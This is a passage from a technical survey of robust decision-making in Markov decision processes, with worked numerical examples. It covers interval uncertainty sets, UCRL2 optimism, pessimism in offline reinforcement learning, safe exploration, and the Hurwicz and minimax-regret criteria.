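Unlike the guarantee at the start of the section, this one allows exceptions. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) distinguishes worst-case robustness, which covers every model in a set, from probabilistic robustness, which covers most models under a distribution. The drone result is probabilistic. It also requires future conditions to come from the same distribution as the sample, so a policy tested on summer days has no guarantee for winter storms.

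### Dynamics outside the set

In an interval MDP with discounted rewards, the worst-case policy guarantees the same minimum value whether the transition probabilities are fixed (static choice) or can change at each step (dynamic choice). The guarantee therefore holds even if the true probabilities drift, as long as they stay within their intervals, but it can fail if they drift outside. If the machine behind "variable" wears out and $p$ falls from 0.775 to 0.65, a planner who relied on the interval from 0.732 to 0.818 gets 0.65, less than "steady" would have given. More data from before the wear would only have narrowed the interval around the old value of $p$.

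*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) warns against using Hoeffding's inequality when the model may shift. Suilen and colleagues tested such a shift on a chain of 30 states, with the aim of reaching the last state at the lowest expected cost. Midway through learning, they swapped the transition probabilities so that the action that had been best was now wrong. They left the Hoeffding intervals out of this test because PAC guarantees "lose all meaning" after such a change.

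Their own method treats the current interval as if it came from a certain number of earlier trials. When new results conflict with the interval, the method gives the earlier trials less weight. For example, if the lower bound is 0.7 with a weight of 50 trials, and the next 100 trials bring 40 successes, the new bound is $(50\cdot0.7+40)/150=0.5$. A cap on the weight prevents old data from dominating permanently. With this cap, the method found the best policy both before and after the swap, whereas point estimates and another interval-based learning method did not. The method adapts well but has no stated probability that its intervals contain the true values.

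When rewards are discounted, a small error in the set can lower the robust policy's value only a limited amount below its floor, because Lobel and Parr's bound applies to any fixed policy. Suppose that, for every state and action, the true distribution is within an $L_1$ distance of 0.02 of one model in the set. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the policy's value is at most 0.83 below the floor, on a scale from 0 to 10. No such bound holds for undiscounted goals, as the three-state example showed.

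*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead takes a policy as given and computes how far the model can deviate before the policy's value falls below a chosen threshold. The paper studies errors in what the controller observes, but the idea applies equally to transition probabilities. With an estimate of 0.775 for "variable", the planner can tolerate an error of up to 0.075 before "steady" becomes the better choice. An engineer can then judge whether such an error is plausible without first choosing an uncertainty set.

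Robust training can also help in conditions outside the training range, although no theorem guarantees this. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, trained controllers for a simulated four-rotor drone carrying a load on a cable. During training, their method gives more weight to simulated models in which the current policy does badly and, within each model, to unfavourable next states. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

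Within the normal range, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and random disturbances twice as strong.

| Controller | Tracking error, normal range | Tracking error, harder test | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Robust method | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The robust controller lost almost no performance under normal conditions. The errors in the harder test exclude flights that crashed, so they probably understate the difference between the controllers. However, the crash rates come from 20 episodes, and 20 flights without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

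Robust policies do not always outperform the nominal policy when transitions change. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) tests policies on a five-state simulated MDP with increasingly altered transitions. The nominal policy deteriorated sharply, but the robust policies did not all outperform it until the alteration exceeded 0.6 on the paper's scale. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports a similar advantage under large changes, and notes that choosing a suitable uncertainty set requires some prior knowledge of the likely change.

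### When the model leaves something out

An uncertainty set covers errors in the transition probabilities, but the states may also leave out variables that affect the transitions. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a policy on a simplified quadrotor model without the inner controller that tilts the aircraft to the commanded angle. On the full system, safety violations occurred where this controller followed its commands poorly. The next position then depended on the actual tilt, which the simplified state did not include.

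Delays cause a similar problem. If a command takes effect only after 60 milliseconds, the next state depends on earlier commands as well as the current one, which breaks the Markov assumption. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) includes a delay of this length in its tests and states that its certificate, which assumes an ideal model, does not extend to delayed or mismatched dynamics.

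The planner can often fix the model by adding the missing information to the state, such as the tilt or the last few commands. Widening the intervals can also work. If they contain the true probabilities for every possible tilt, the floor remains valid for discounted rewards, as it does when a planner merges similar states into blocks. But the trials must then cover the full range of tilts, and the floor may become very low.

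Treating shared parameters as independent, as interval MDPs do, is a safe mistake, because it can only lower the floor.

### An average over runs

A guaranteed success probability of 0.7 still allows three runs in ten to fail, and a lower bound on expected reward applies only to the average over runs. Suppose that, under the worst-case transition probabilities, one policy earns 10 in every run, while another earns 0 or 30 with equal probability. Their expected rewards are 10 and 15, so the second policy is better under the worst-case criterion, even though it earns nothing half of the time.

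An operator with many independent runs may care most about the average. If each of 1,000 runs succeeds with probability at least 0.7, the chance of fewer than 650 successes is below 1%. An operator with only one run can choose another objective, such as the probability of earning at least 8. That probability is 1 under the first policy and 1/2 under the second. The planner can maximise its worst-case value once the state includes the reward so far.

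Transition probabilities also don't determine what would have happened in a particular past run under different actions. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients, and a patient who took the first was not cured. The second would also have failed if both drugs cure the same people, but it would have worked if they cure opposite halves of the population. Both possibilities fit the same MDP. Lally and colleagues therefore compute bounds that cover both the possible causal explanations and the statistical uncertainty, under assumptions that rule out some unintuitive explanations. They then use robust value iteration to find the fewest changes of action that would have led to a better outcome.

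### Harm has to be in the objective

The worst-case policy gives a guarantee only about what the objective measures. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a busy plaza or use an empty service corridor. The plaza route delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.95, but the robot may knock someone over in up to 10% of runs. The corridor route delivers it with probability at least 0.9 and endangers nobody. A planner who maximises the worst-case probability of delivery sends the robot across the plaza, because the objective doesn't include the risk to people.

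Both drone studies with interval models use a reach-avoid objective, which counts a run as a success only if the system reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state. If knocking someone over is forbidden, the plaza route can guarantee a success probability of only 0.85, so the robust policy takes the corridor.

Even this objective treats all failures alike. A drone that is guaranteed to succeed with probability 0.75 may crash in the remaining quarter of its flights, or it may only arrive late. If a crash is much worse, the planner can set a separate limit on its worst-case probability. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* reports the two kinds of failure separately. In its tests, winds of up to 3 m/s never caused a physical safety failure, but the aircraft began to miss deadlines at lower wind speeds.

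## Optimism for exploring and pessimism for fixed data

Unlike a designer, a learner in an unknown system can't choose the best-case transition probabilities, but it may still do well to plan as if it could, provided it gets to try the plan and see the result.

Suppose the controller in the steady/variable example faces the same choice over and over. It knows that "steady" succeeds with probability 0.7 and "variable" with some fixed $p$ between 0.6 and 0.95. A robust planner takes "steady" every time and so never learns anything about $p$. If $p$ is 0.8, this costs 0.1 per run for ever. An optimistic learner takes "variable", which is the right choice if $p$ is 0.8. If $p$ is 0.6, it loses 0.1 per run, but each run is also a trial. With 95% Hoeffding intervals and an observed success rate of 0.6, the upper end of the interval drops below 0.7 after 185 trials. The learner then switches to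 "steady", having lost about 18 successes in all. (Checking after every run requires somewhat wider intervals, and so more trials.)

Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) gives the intuition that a learner incurs no regret if its optimism is justified, and otherwise soon gathers the evidence that corrects its mistake.

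### UCRL2

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Jaksch, Ortner and Auer turned the principle into UCRL2, an algorithm for MDPs. The learner knows only the $S$ states and the $A$ actions available in each. It collects rewards between 0 and 1 in one long run without discounting. Its total regret after $T$ steps is $T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$, where $\rho^*$ is the best long-run average reward in the true model and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

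UCRL2 works in episodes. At the start of each one, at step $t$, it has tried each state-action pair some number of times $N(s,a)$. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and mean rewards from the observed frequencies and averages.
2. Form the set of all models whose probabilities and rewards are close enough to these estimates. For probabilities, the $L_1$ distance may be at most $$d(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}}.$$
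3. Find a policy and a model in the set whose average reward is within $1/\sqrt t$ of the best-case value.
4. Follow the policy until the number of trials of some pair has doubled, then start a new episode.

The confidence sets are wide. With 10 states, 10 actions and $\delta=0.05$, a state-action pair that the learner has tried 10,000 times in a million steps still has $d\approx0.53$, so the planner can move about a quarter of the probability to other successors.

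Step 3 is the sup-sup problem. UCRL2 solves it by extended value iteration, which uses the optimistic Bellman equation without discounting. For an $L_1$ ball, the inner maximum adds $d/2$ to the probability of the best successor and takes it from the worst ones, much as the ordering algorithm does for intervals. Every action can then reach the state that currently looks best, which prevents the undiscounted iteration from cycling. The iteration stops when the largest and smallest increases in value over all states differ by less than $1/\sqrt t$. Jaksch and colleagues point out that Tewari and Bartlett gave no bound on the error of their interval method after finitely many rounds.

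The doubling rule means the learner rarely has to plan. With 10 states and 10 actions, a million steps contain at most about 1,600 episodes.

### Either the plan works or the set shrinks

The regret bound depends on the diameter $D$ of the true MDP. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these averages. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret of UCRL2 satisfies

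$$T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\;\le\;34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}\qquad\text{for every } T>1.$$

If the set contains the true model, the optimistic model has an average reward $\tilde\rho$ of at least $\rho^*-1/\sqrt t$. If the policy also earns $\tilde\rho$ in the true model, the learner has almost no regret. If it earns less, some of the state-action pairs it visits must behave differently in the true model than in the optimistic one, and visiting them gives the learner the data it was missing.

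The optimistic and true distributions both lie within $d$ of the estimate, so they are at most $2d$ apart. The values of any two states in the optimistic plan differ by at most $D$, because the learner could travel from the worse state to the better one in $D$ steps on average and would miss at most $D$ in reward. The learner therefore loses at most $2d\cdot D/2=dD$ per visit, apart from a smaller error in the rewards.

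Since $d$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, the losses from $N$ visits to one pair add up to a multiple of $\sqrt N$. The sum over all $SA$ pairs is largest when the learner splits its $T$ steps equally among them, which gives a multiple of $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D$ and by the $\sqrt S$ in the formula for $d$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

Average regret per step thus falls to zero, but with 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound guarantees an average below 0.1 only after about 1.4 trillion steps. Jaksch and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some MDP of the given size, which in this example is about 670 after a million steps. Growth with $\sqrt T$ is therefore unavoidable, and the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, a logarithmic factor and a large constant.

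Later analyses narrowed this difference. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) replaces $DS$ in the main term with $\sqrt{D\Gamma S}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of successors of any action. If each action has at most three successors, this reduces the factor in the example from 200 to about 24. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* replaces the diameter with a quantity that also accounts for the rewards collected on the way.

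### Mistakes that the learner cannot undo

The argument assumes that the learner can recover from its experiments. Jaksch and colleagues explain that a poor action may lead to a bad part of the MDP, from which the learner may need up to $D$ steps to return. If one action wrecks the robot, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. An optimistic learner has no reason to avoid such an action until the robot is already wrecked.

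Unreachable states cause a subtler problem. Suppose the learner has never seen a certain state, which might give a reward of 1 at every step. However often it fails to get there, the confidence set still allows a small positive probability of success. Without discounting, any positive probability makes the best-case average reward 1, so UCRL2 may keep trying forever. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that no efficient learner can achieve logarithmic regret in this setting without prior knowledge, although UCRL2 can when the diameter is finite. The regret of the paper's algorithm, TUCRL, grew like $\sqrt T$ in tests with an infinite diameter.

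The learner also must keep receiving data from the system it is trying to control. For systems that change a limited number of times, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 on a fixed schedule to discard old data, and the regret bound grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

### Choosing from data that will not grow

In offline reinforcement learning, the planner has a fixed set of records, such as past treatments and their outcomes, and cannot run any trials. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that planning from such records can go badly even when most of them concern the best action. In their example, the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0.

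Suppose the records contain 500 trials of the best action and one trial of each of ten others, each worth 1/4. With probability 0.94, at least one of the ten paid 1 in its only trial. A planner that picks the highest average then chooses one of these worse actions. An optimistic planner does no better, since it adds the largest bonus to the actions with the fewest trials. In online learning the next few trials would expose the mistake, but a planner with fixed data gets no more trials.

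More data of the same kind does not always help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any number of records from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best action accounts for more than 90% of the data, yet choosing the action with the highest average loses almost 0.3 in expectation.

Selecting the action with the highest average introduces bias, even though the errors in the averages are unbiased. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the planner has one observation of each, with standard normal noise, the highest observation averages about 1.54. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) relates this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, to MDPs, where it persists through the whole planning period. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls it spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the errors and the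 choice.

### How pessimism limits the loss

A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty from each average and picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound. If action $a$ has average $\hat r(a)$ over $N(a)$ trials and there are $K$ actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

$$\hat r(a)-b(a),\qquad b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the best action in the example has a penalty of 0.08 and a lower bound of 0.42. An action that gave a reward of 1 in its only trial has a penalty of 1.74, so its lower bound is $-0.74$. The planner therefore chooses the best action. This choice is also the worst-case policy for the set of models in which each mean reward lies within $b(a)$ of its observed average.

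A short calculation shows why the two attitudes suit different settings. Suppose every interval contains the true mean $r(a)$, and let $a^*$ be the best action. If $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound, then

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a^*)-b(a^*)\;\ge\;r(a^*)-2b(a^*).$$

If $\hat a$ instead has the highest upper bound, the same steps give

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)+b(\hat a)-2b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a^*)+b(a^*)-2b(\hat a)\;\ge\;r(a^*)-2b(\hat a).$$

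The optimist's loss depends on how uncertain the chosen action is. In online learning, this is harmless in the long run because choosing an action reduces its uncertainty. With fixed data, the uncertainty remains, and the optimist tends to choose highly uncertain actions. The pessimist's loss depends only on how well the data cover the best action.

Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for MDPs with a fixed number of steps $H$. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the estimated value of each action, where an optimistic learner would add a bonus. If the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

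$$V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits in the true model. If a run has 50 steps and the penalty over these states and actions averages 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 1, even if the data contain nothing about any other states and actions.

The coefficient $C^*$ measures coverage as the smallest factor such that the optimal policy visits no state-action pair more than $C^*$ times as often as the pair appears in the data. If the data come from the optimal policy, $C^*=1$. Suppose there is a single choice among 11 actions and the data contain 10,000 records. With 90% confidence, the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues limits the loss to 0.07 if half of the records concern the best action ($C^*=2$) and to 0.49 if only 1% do ($C^*=100$). If the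 best action never appears in the data, $C^*$ is infinite, but the pessimistic planner still does nearly as well as the best action that the data cover well.

For discounted MDPs, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that pessimistic value iteration comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with about

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

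samples, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can manage with substantially fewer in the worst case. Earlier bounds for simple pessimistic methods had $(1-\gamma)^5$ in the denominator, which at $\gamma=0.99$ means 10,000 times as many samples.

Copying the most frequent action in fixed data sometimes works better than pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half of the records, the expected loss from copying falls exponentially with the number of records. Lower confidence bounds cannot both match this rate and keep their guarantee for data with poorer coverage.

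### An experiment without pessimism

By 2025 most offline methods used some form of pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as maximising the worst-case value over models consistent with the data, and tests what happens without pessimism. Its program, NEUBAY, trains 100 models on the data and looks for a policy with a high average value across them. The policy has memory, so it can adapt to the true system once in use.

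Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, but its data contain only the first, which succeeds half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes the first action. An agent like NEUBAY's briefly tries the second and keeps whichever is better. It loses a little reward if the second is worse and gains a lot if the second is much better.

The main tests used 33 data sets from simulated robot tasks. Scores were scaled so that 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one.

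| Benchmark | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score so far on seven data sets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. It did relatively well on poor data and on data with moderate coverage. It was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 data sets with narrow coverage, which fits the theory.

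Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. A small penalty left the D4RL locomotion average almost unchanged, while a large one reduced it to 57.4. But on one of the locomotion data sets, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze, even a small penalty made NEUBAY much worse, so a lack of pessimism alone can't explain the large gap in the last row.

Without pessimism, the program needed another way to avoid inflated estimates. It simulated runs of several dozen to several hundred steps, so that each estimate depended less on the predicted value of the final state. When a stricter limit on model uncertainty shortened these runs, the average locomotion score fell to 22.5.

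The scores probably overstate how well all the methods perform. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each data set by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. A planner who has only fixed data cannot do this.

### From old data to new trials

Many learners start with old records and then collect new data. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this case for repeated choices among a fixed set of actions. With only one choice left, an optimistic learner may try the one action that the records barely cover, even when they show several good alternatives. Over thousands of choices, a pessimistic learner may never discover that the barely covered action is the best. The paper's algorithm moves from pessimism towards optimism as the number of choices grows, and at any point it does nearly as well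 as the better of the two approaches.

The best balance also depends on how much the new task differs from the old one. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies that weigh predicted reward against model uncertainty in different ways. In its first experiments, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The full method keeps the pool and learns online which policy to use in each state. "Optimistic" has a weaker meaning here than in UCRL2, because the policy maximises predicted reward with neither a penalty nor a bonus for uncertainty.

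### Exploring within safe limits

Neither of these methods guarantees that the learner does no harm while it explores. For that, it can use one confidence set in two ways, with a pessimistic estimate to decide which policies are permissible and an optimistic one to choose among them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}V_M(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \inf_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Pr\nolimits_M^{\pi}(\text{no harm})\;\ge\;c.$$

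The two halves may use different models, one the best for reward and the other the worst for safety. As long as the set contains the true model, every policy the learner tries meets the safety limit, including those that turn out to earn little reward. New data shrink the set, which can add permissible policies but not remove any. If "harm" includes getting stuck, the constraint also limits the risk of the irreversible mistakes that UCRL2 cannot handle.

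The limit can also apply to performance. Sentenac and colleagues note that the old data often come from the policy in current use, so a replacement should not do worse. Suppose an operator uses "steady" and will accept an expected loss of at most 5% while learning about "variable". The guarantee must then be at least 0.665 per run. Since "variable" may be as bad as 0.6, the learner can choose it in up to 35% of runs. If "variable" succeeds in 80% of its trials, the lower end of its Hoeffding interval passes 0.665 after 102 trials, and the learner may then choose it every time. The guarantee slows learning, because at 35% of runs those 102 trials take about 290 runs.

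A safety limit can also prevent exploration. Suppose a robot must pass a staircase, where a slip means a fall, and the operator allows a risk of at most 1%. With no data about the floor, the worst-case risk exceeds 1%, so the robot can't take the route and therefore can't collect data there. An interval MDP treats each place separately, so data from other places can't lower this worst-case risk. But if the floor is known to be equally slippery in a wide corridor, where a slip does no harm, the robot can test it there. After 299 crossings without a slip, the risk is below 1% with 95% confidence, and the robot may pass the staircase.

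## Choosing a policy between the two extremes

A planner who can neither choose the model nor learn much about it before acting must still choose a policy. The usual choice is the robust policy, and the usual complaint is that it is too cautious. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone flying in wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

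The worst-case guarantee holds for every model in the set, so it does not assume that the wind will be unfavorable. A stronger objection is that a planner may give up a great deal in most models for a little protection in one. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) compares an action worth between 4.8 and 6 with another worth between 4.7 and 950. A planner using the worst-case rule picks the first because its minimum is 0.1 higher, and so gives up a possible gain of hundreds.

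Interval models make this worse because they allow every transition to take its worst value at once. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the wind may push a drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both. Suppose a robot has to cross ten stretches of floor, and its probability of crossing each is between 0.9 and 1. The worst-case probability of crossing all ten is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. If the ten probabilities were independent and uniform draws from that range, the overall probability would fall below 0.51 only about 5% of the time.

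Worst-case caution is reasonable, though, if a single cause, such as a wet floor, gives all ten stretches the same probability. The overall probability then falls below 0.37 in 5% of cases. An interval model does not record whether the stretches share such a cause.

### Breaking ties among robust policies

The cheapest remedy leaves the guarantee untouched. Several policies may attain the worst-case value, and a solver normally returns whichever it finds first. Abate and colleagues choose among them by dominance. Policy $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ if

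$$V_M(\pi)\ge V_M(\pi')\ \text{ for every } M\in\mathcal{M},\quad\text{and}\quad V_M(\pi)>V_M(\pi')\ \text{ for at least one } M\in\mathcal{M}.$$

A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it. Abate and colleagues prove that when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, at least one robust policy is best-effort.

Their example has two states, "off" and "on". The controller starts in "off", where it earns nothing, and earns 1 per step in "on". A slow action switches the system on with probability $\xi$ and a fast action with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Once on, the system switches off with probability 0.5 at each step. At $\xi=0$ it never switches on, so every policy has worst-case value 0 and is robust. For any other $\xi$ the fast action is strictly better, so only the policy that always takes it is best-effort. With a discount factor of 0.9, the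 controller earns 2.47 by always taking the fast action and 1.41 by always taking the slow one at $\xi=0.1$, and 6.21 and 4.50 at $\xi=0.5$.

A second run of value iteration often finds such a policy. The planner keeps only the robust policies and maximises the best-case value among them. If only one policy attains this maximum, it is best-effort. Any policy that dominated it would have at least as high a value in every model, so that policy would also be robust and attain the maximum, which contradicts uniqueness.

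Two policies can have the same worst-case value and the same best-case value. Suppose one action makes a single attempt at a goal worth 1, while another keeps trying until it succeeds. Each attempt takes one step and succeeds with the same unknown probability $x$, anywhere from 0 to 1. At $\gamma=0.9$ both actions are worth 0 at $x=0$ and 0.9 at $x=1$, but at $x=0.5$ the single attempt is worth 0.45 and the repeated attempts 0.82. Abate and colleagues break such ties by comparing how steeply the values rise as the model moves away from the worst one. Here the slope at $x=0$ is 0.9 for the single attempt and 9 for repeated attempts, so the controller should keep trying.

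The second run was tested on slippery grids, where a robot has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. For each direction, the robot has two actions, one that slips with a known probability and one that slips with an uncertain probability no higher than that. The two are equally good in the worst case, and the uncertain action is never worse. The policy from the verification program PRISM chose the uncertain action in 21% to 90% of the states, depending largely on which action the input file listed first. After the second run, the policy chose it in every state. The extra run roughly doubled the time on a grid of 100 states, from 2 to 4 seconds, but added only about 11% on grids of 10,000 states.

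These grids contain a tie in every state by design, so they don't show how often ties occur in practice. The rule changes nothing when there is no tie. In the steady/variable example, "steady" is the only robust policy, and it still would be if the lower end for "variable" were 0.699 instead of 0.6. Abate and colleagues mention almost robust policies as a next step. For instance, a planner willing to lower the worst case from 0.70 to 0.68 could choose "variable" in 20% of runs, which would raise the best case from 0.70 to 0.75.

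### Weighing the worst case against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule in 1951 that makes this trade explicit. The planner picks a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\inf_{M\in\mathcal{M}}V_M(\pi)\;+\;\lambda\,\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}V_M(\pi).$$

The Hurwicz criterion is the worst-case rule when $\lambda=0$ and the best-case rule when $\lambda=1$. *Improving Algorithms for Decision Making with the Hurwicz Criterion* (Nakharutai and Troffaes, 2021) describes it as a well-known criterion for severe uncertainty. "Steady" scores 0.7 for every $\lambda$, and "variable" scores $0.6+0.35\lambda$, so "variable" scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.29. For the pair of actions worth up to 6 and up to 950, a $\lambda$ just over 0.0001 reverses the choice.

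The data don't determine the weight. The rule also uses only the two extremes, so it gives "variable" the same score whether $p$ is probably near 0.6 or near 0.95.

A more awkward problem is that the planner may want to abandon the plan halfway. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability between 0 and 1. If it opens, the planner can choose a safe action that succeeds with probability 0.4 or an uncertain action that succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.7. Let $\lambda=1/2$. Before the door, both plans have worst-case value 0, so the safe plan scores 0.2 and the uncertain one 0.35, and the planner intends to take the uncertain action. Once through the door, the planner prefers the safe action, because it now scores 0.4 while the uncertain one still scores 0.35.

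A Bellman equation works backwards from the later choice, so it would return a different plan from the one the rule ranks highest at the start. In *Optimizing the Hurwicz criterion in decision trees with imprecise probabilities*, Jeantet and Spanjaard (2009) prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard for non-separable trees (roughly, trees where the uncertainty at one point is linked to the uncertainty at another). For separable trees, they use dynamic programming with two criteria.

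The planner can also postpone the choice of a weight. In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2017) score each policy in an interval MDP by its worst-case value, its best-case value and its value in an average model. Without combining the three values, they look for every deterministic policy that no other policy can improve on in one value without doing worse in another. The user then chooses among these policies. There may be exponentially many of them. The exact algorithm repeatedly changes the action in one state and discards dominated policies. They expect it to require a prohibitive amount of computation, so they also offer a faster heuristic that may miss some of the policies.

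### Minimising the largest regret

In a given model, the regret of a policy is the best achievable value minus the value of the policy. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Big(V^*(M)-V_M(\pi)\Big).$$

The largest regret is 0.25 for "steady", at $p=0.95$, and 0.10 for "variable", at $p=0.6$. Randomising between them can reduce the largest regret below 0.10. If the controller takes "variable" with probability $q$, its regret is $0.25(1-q)$ at $p=0.95$ and $0.1q$ at $p=0.6$. The two are equal at $q=5/7\approx0.71$, where the regret is about 0.07.

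This rule limits how far the floor can drop. If the largest regret is $\rho$, the policy earns at least $V^*(M)-\rho$ in every model $M$. Since $V^*(M)$ is never below the worst-case value, the floor drops by at most $\rho$. In the example it drops by exactly $\rho$, from 0.70 to 0.63.

When the planner has to pick one of two actions outright, the minimax-regret choice depends on whether the midpoint of the possible advantage is positive or negative. The advantage of "variable" over "steady" runs from $-0.1$ to $0.25$, so the midpoint is $0.075$ and the choice is "variable". *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) finds the same when a treatment is assigned using bounds on its effect, where minimax regret agrees with a Hurwicz-type rule that also decides by the midpoint.

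Regret also depends on which other actions are available, so adding an action can reverse the choice between two others. For example, a third action might succeed with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.9. Its largest regret is 0.95, so a planner who minimises the largest regret and must choose a single action would not pick it. But "variable" may now fall short of it by as much as 0.30, while the largest regret of "steady" is still 0.25, so the planner switches from "variable" to "steady".

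Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, argue that minimax regret suits medical decisions, where regulators examine a policy before anyone uses it. To compute it they split regret into steps. In a single model without discounting,

$$\text{reg}(s)\;=\;\sum_a\pi(s,a)\Big\{g(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\text{reg}(s')\Big\},$$

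where $g(s,a)$ is the value lost by taking action $a$ once and playing optimally afterwards. They then let nature pick a model at every step, after it has seen the action, from a finite list of sample models.

Rigter and colleagues state that when the uncertainty is independent for each state and action, this is exact and deterministic policies suffice. The steady/variable example contradicts this. If nature sees the action first, it sets $p=0.95$ after "steady" and $p=0.6$ after "variable", so no mixture has a regret below 0.10. If $p$ must be the same for both actions, a mixture can achieve 0.07. Independent probabilities do not make the regrets independent, because the regret of "steady" depends on $p$, which belongs to "variable".

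If the uncertainty is linked across states, Rigter and colleagues let nature change the model only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ reduces nature's unrealistic freedom but increases computation time.

Minimising the largest regret seems to be inherently difficult. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets, where the worst-case value is comparatively easy to compute. Checking that a given policy's regret stays below a given bound is coNP-hard, so even when the policy meets the bound, there is probably no short proof that it does.

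One of their examples shows that the corners of the set no longer suffice. An attempt reaches a prize worth 2 with probability $1-x$ and otherwise leads to a state where the controller can give up or go back and try again. With a discount factor of 1/2, a controller that gives up has regret

$$\frac{1-x}{1-x/4}-(1-x)\;=\;\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

At $x=0$ the first attempt always succeeds, and at $x=1$ no attempt ever does, so giving up has zero regret at either end. The regret is largest near the middle of the interval, at $x=4-2\sqrt3\approx0.54$.

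### Putting probabilities on the models

A planner who knows which models are likely can use that knowledge. The percentile criterion takes a probability distribution over models and a tolerated risk $\varepsilon$, and maximises the value $z$ that the policy reaches with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

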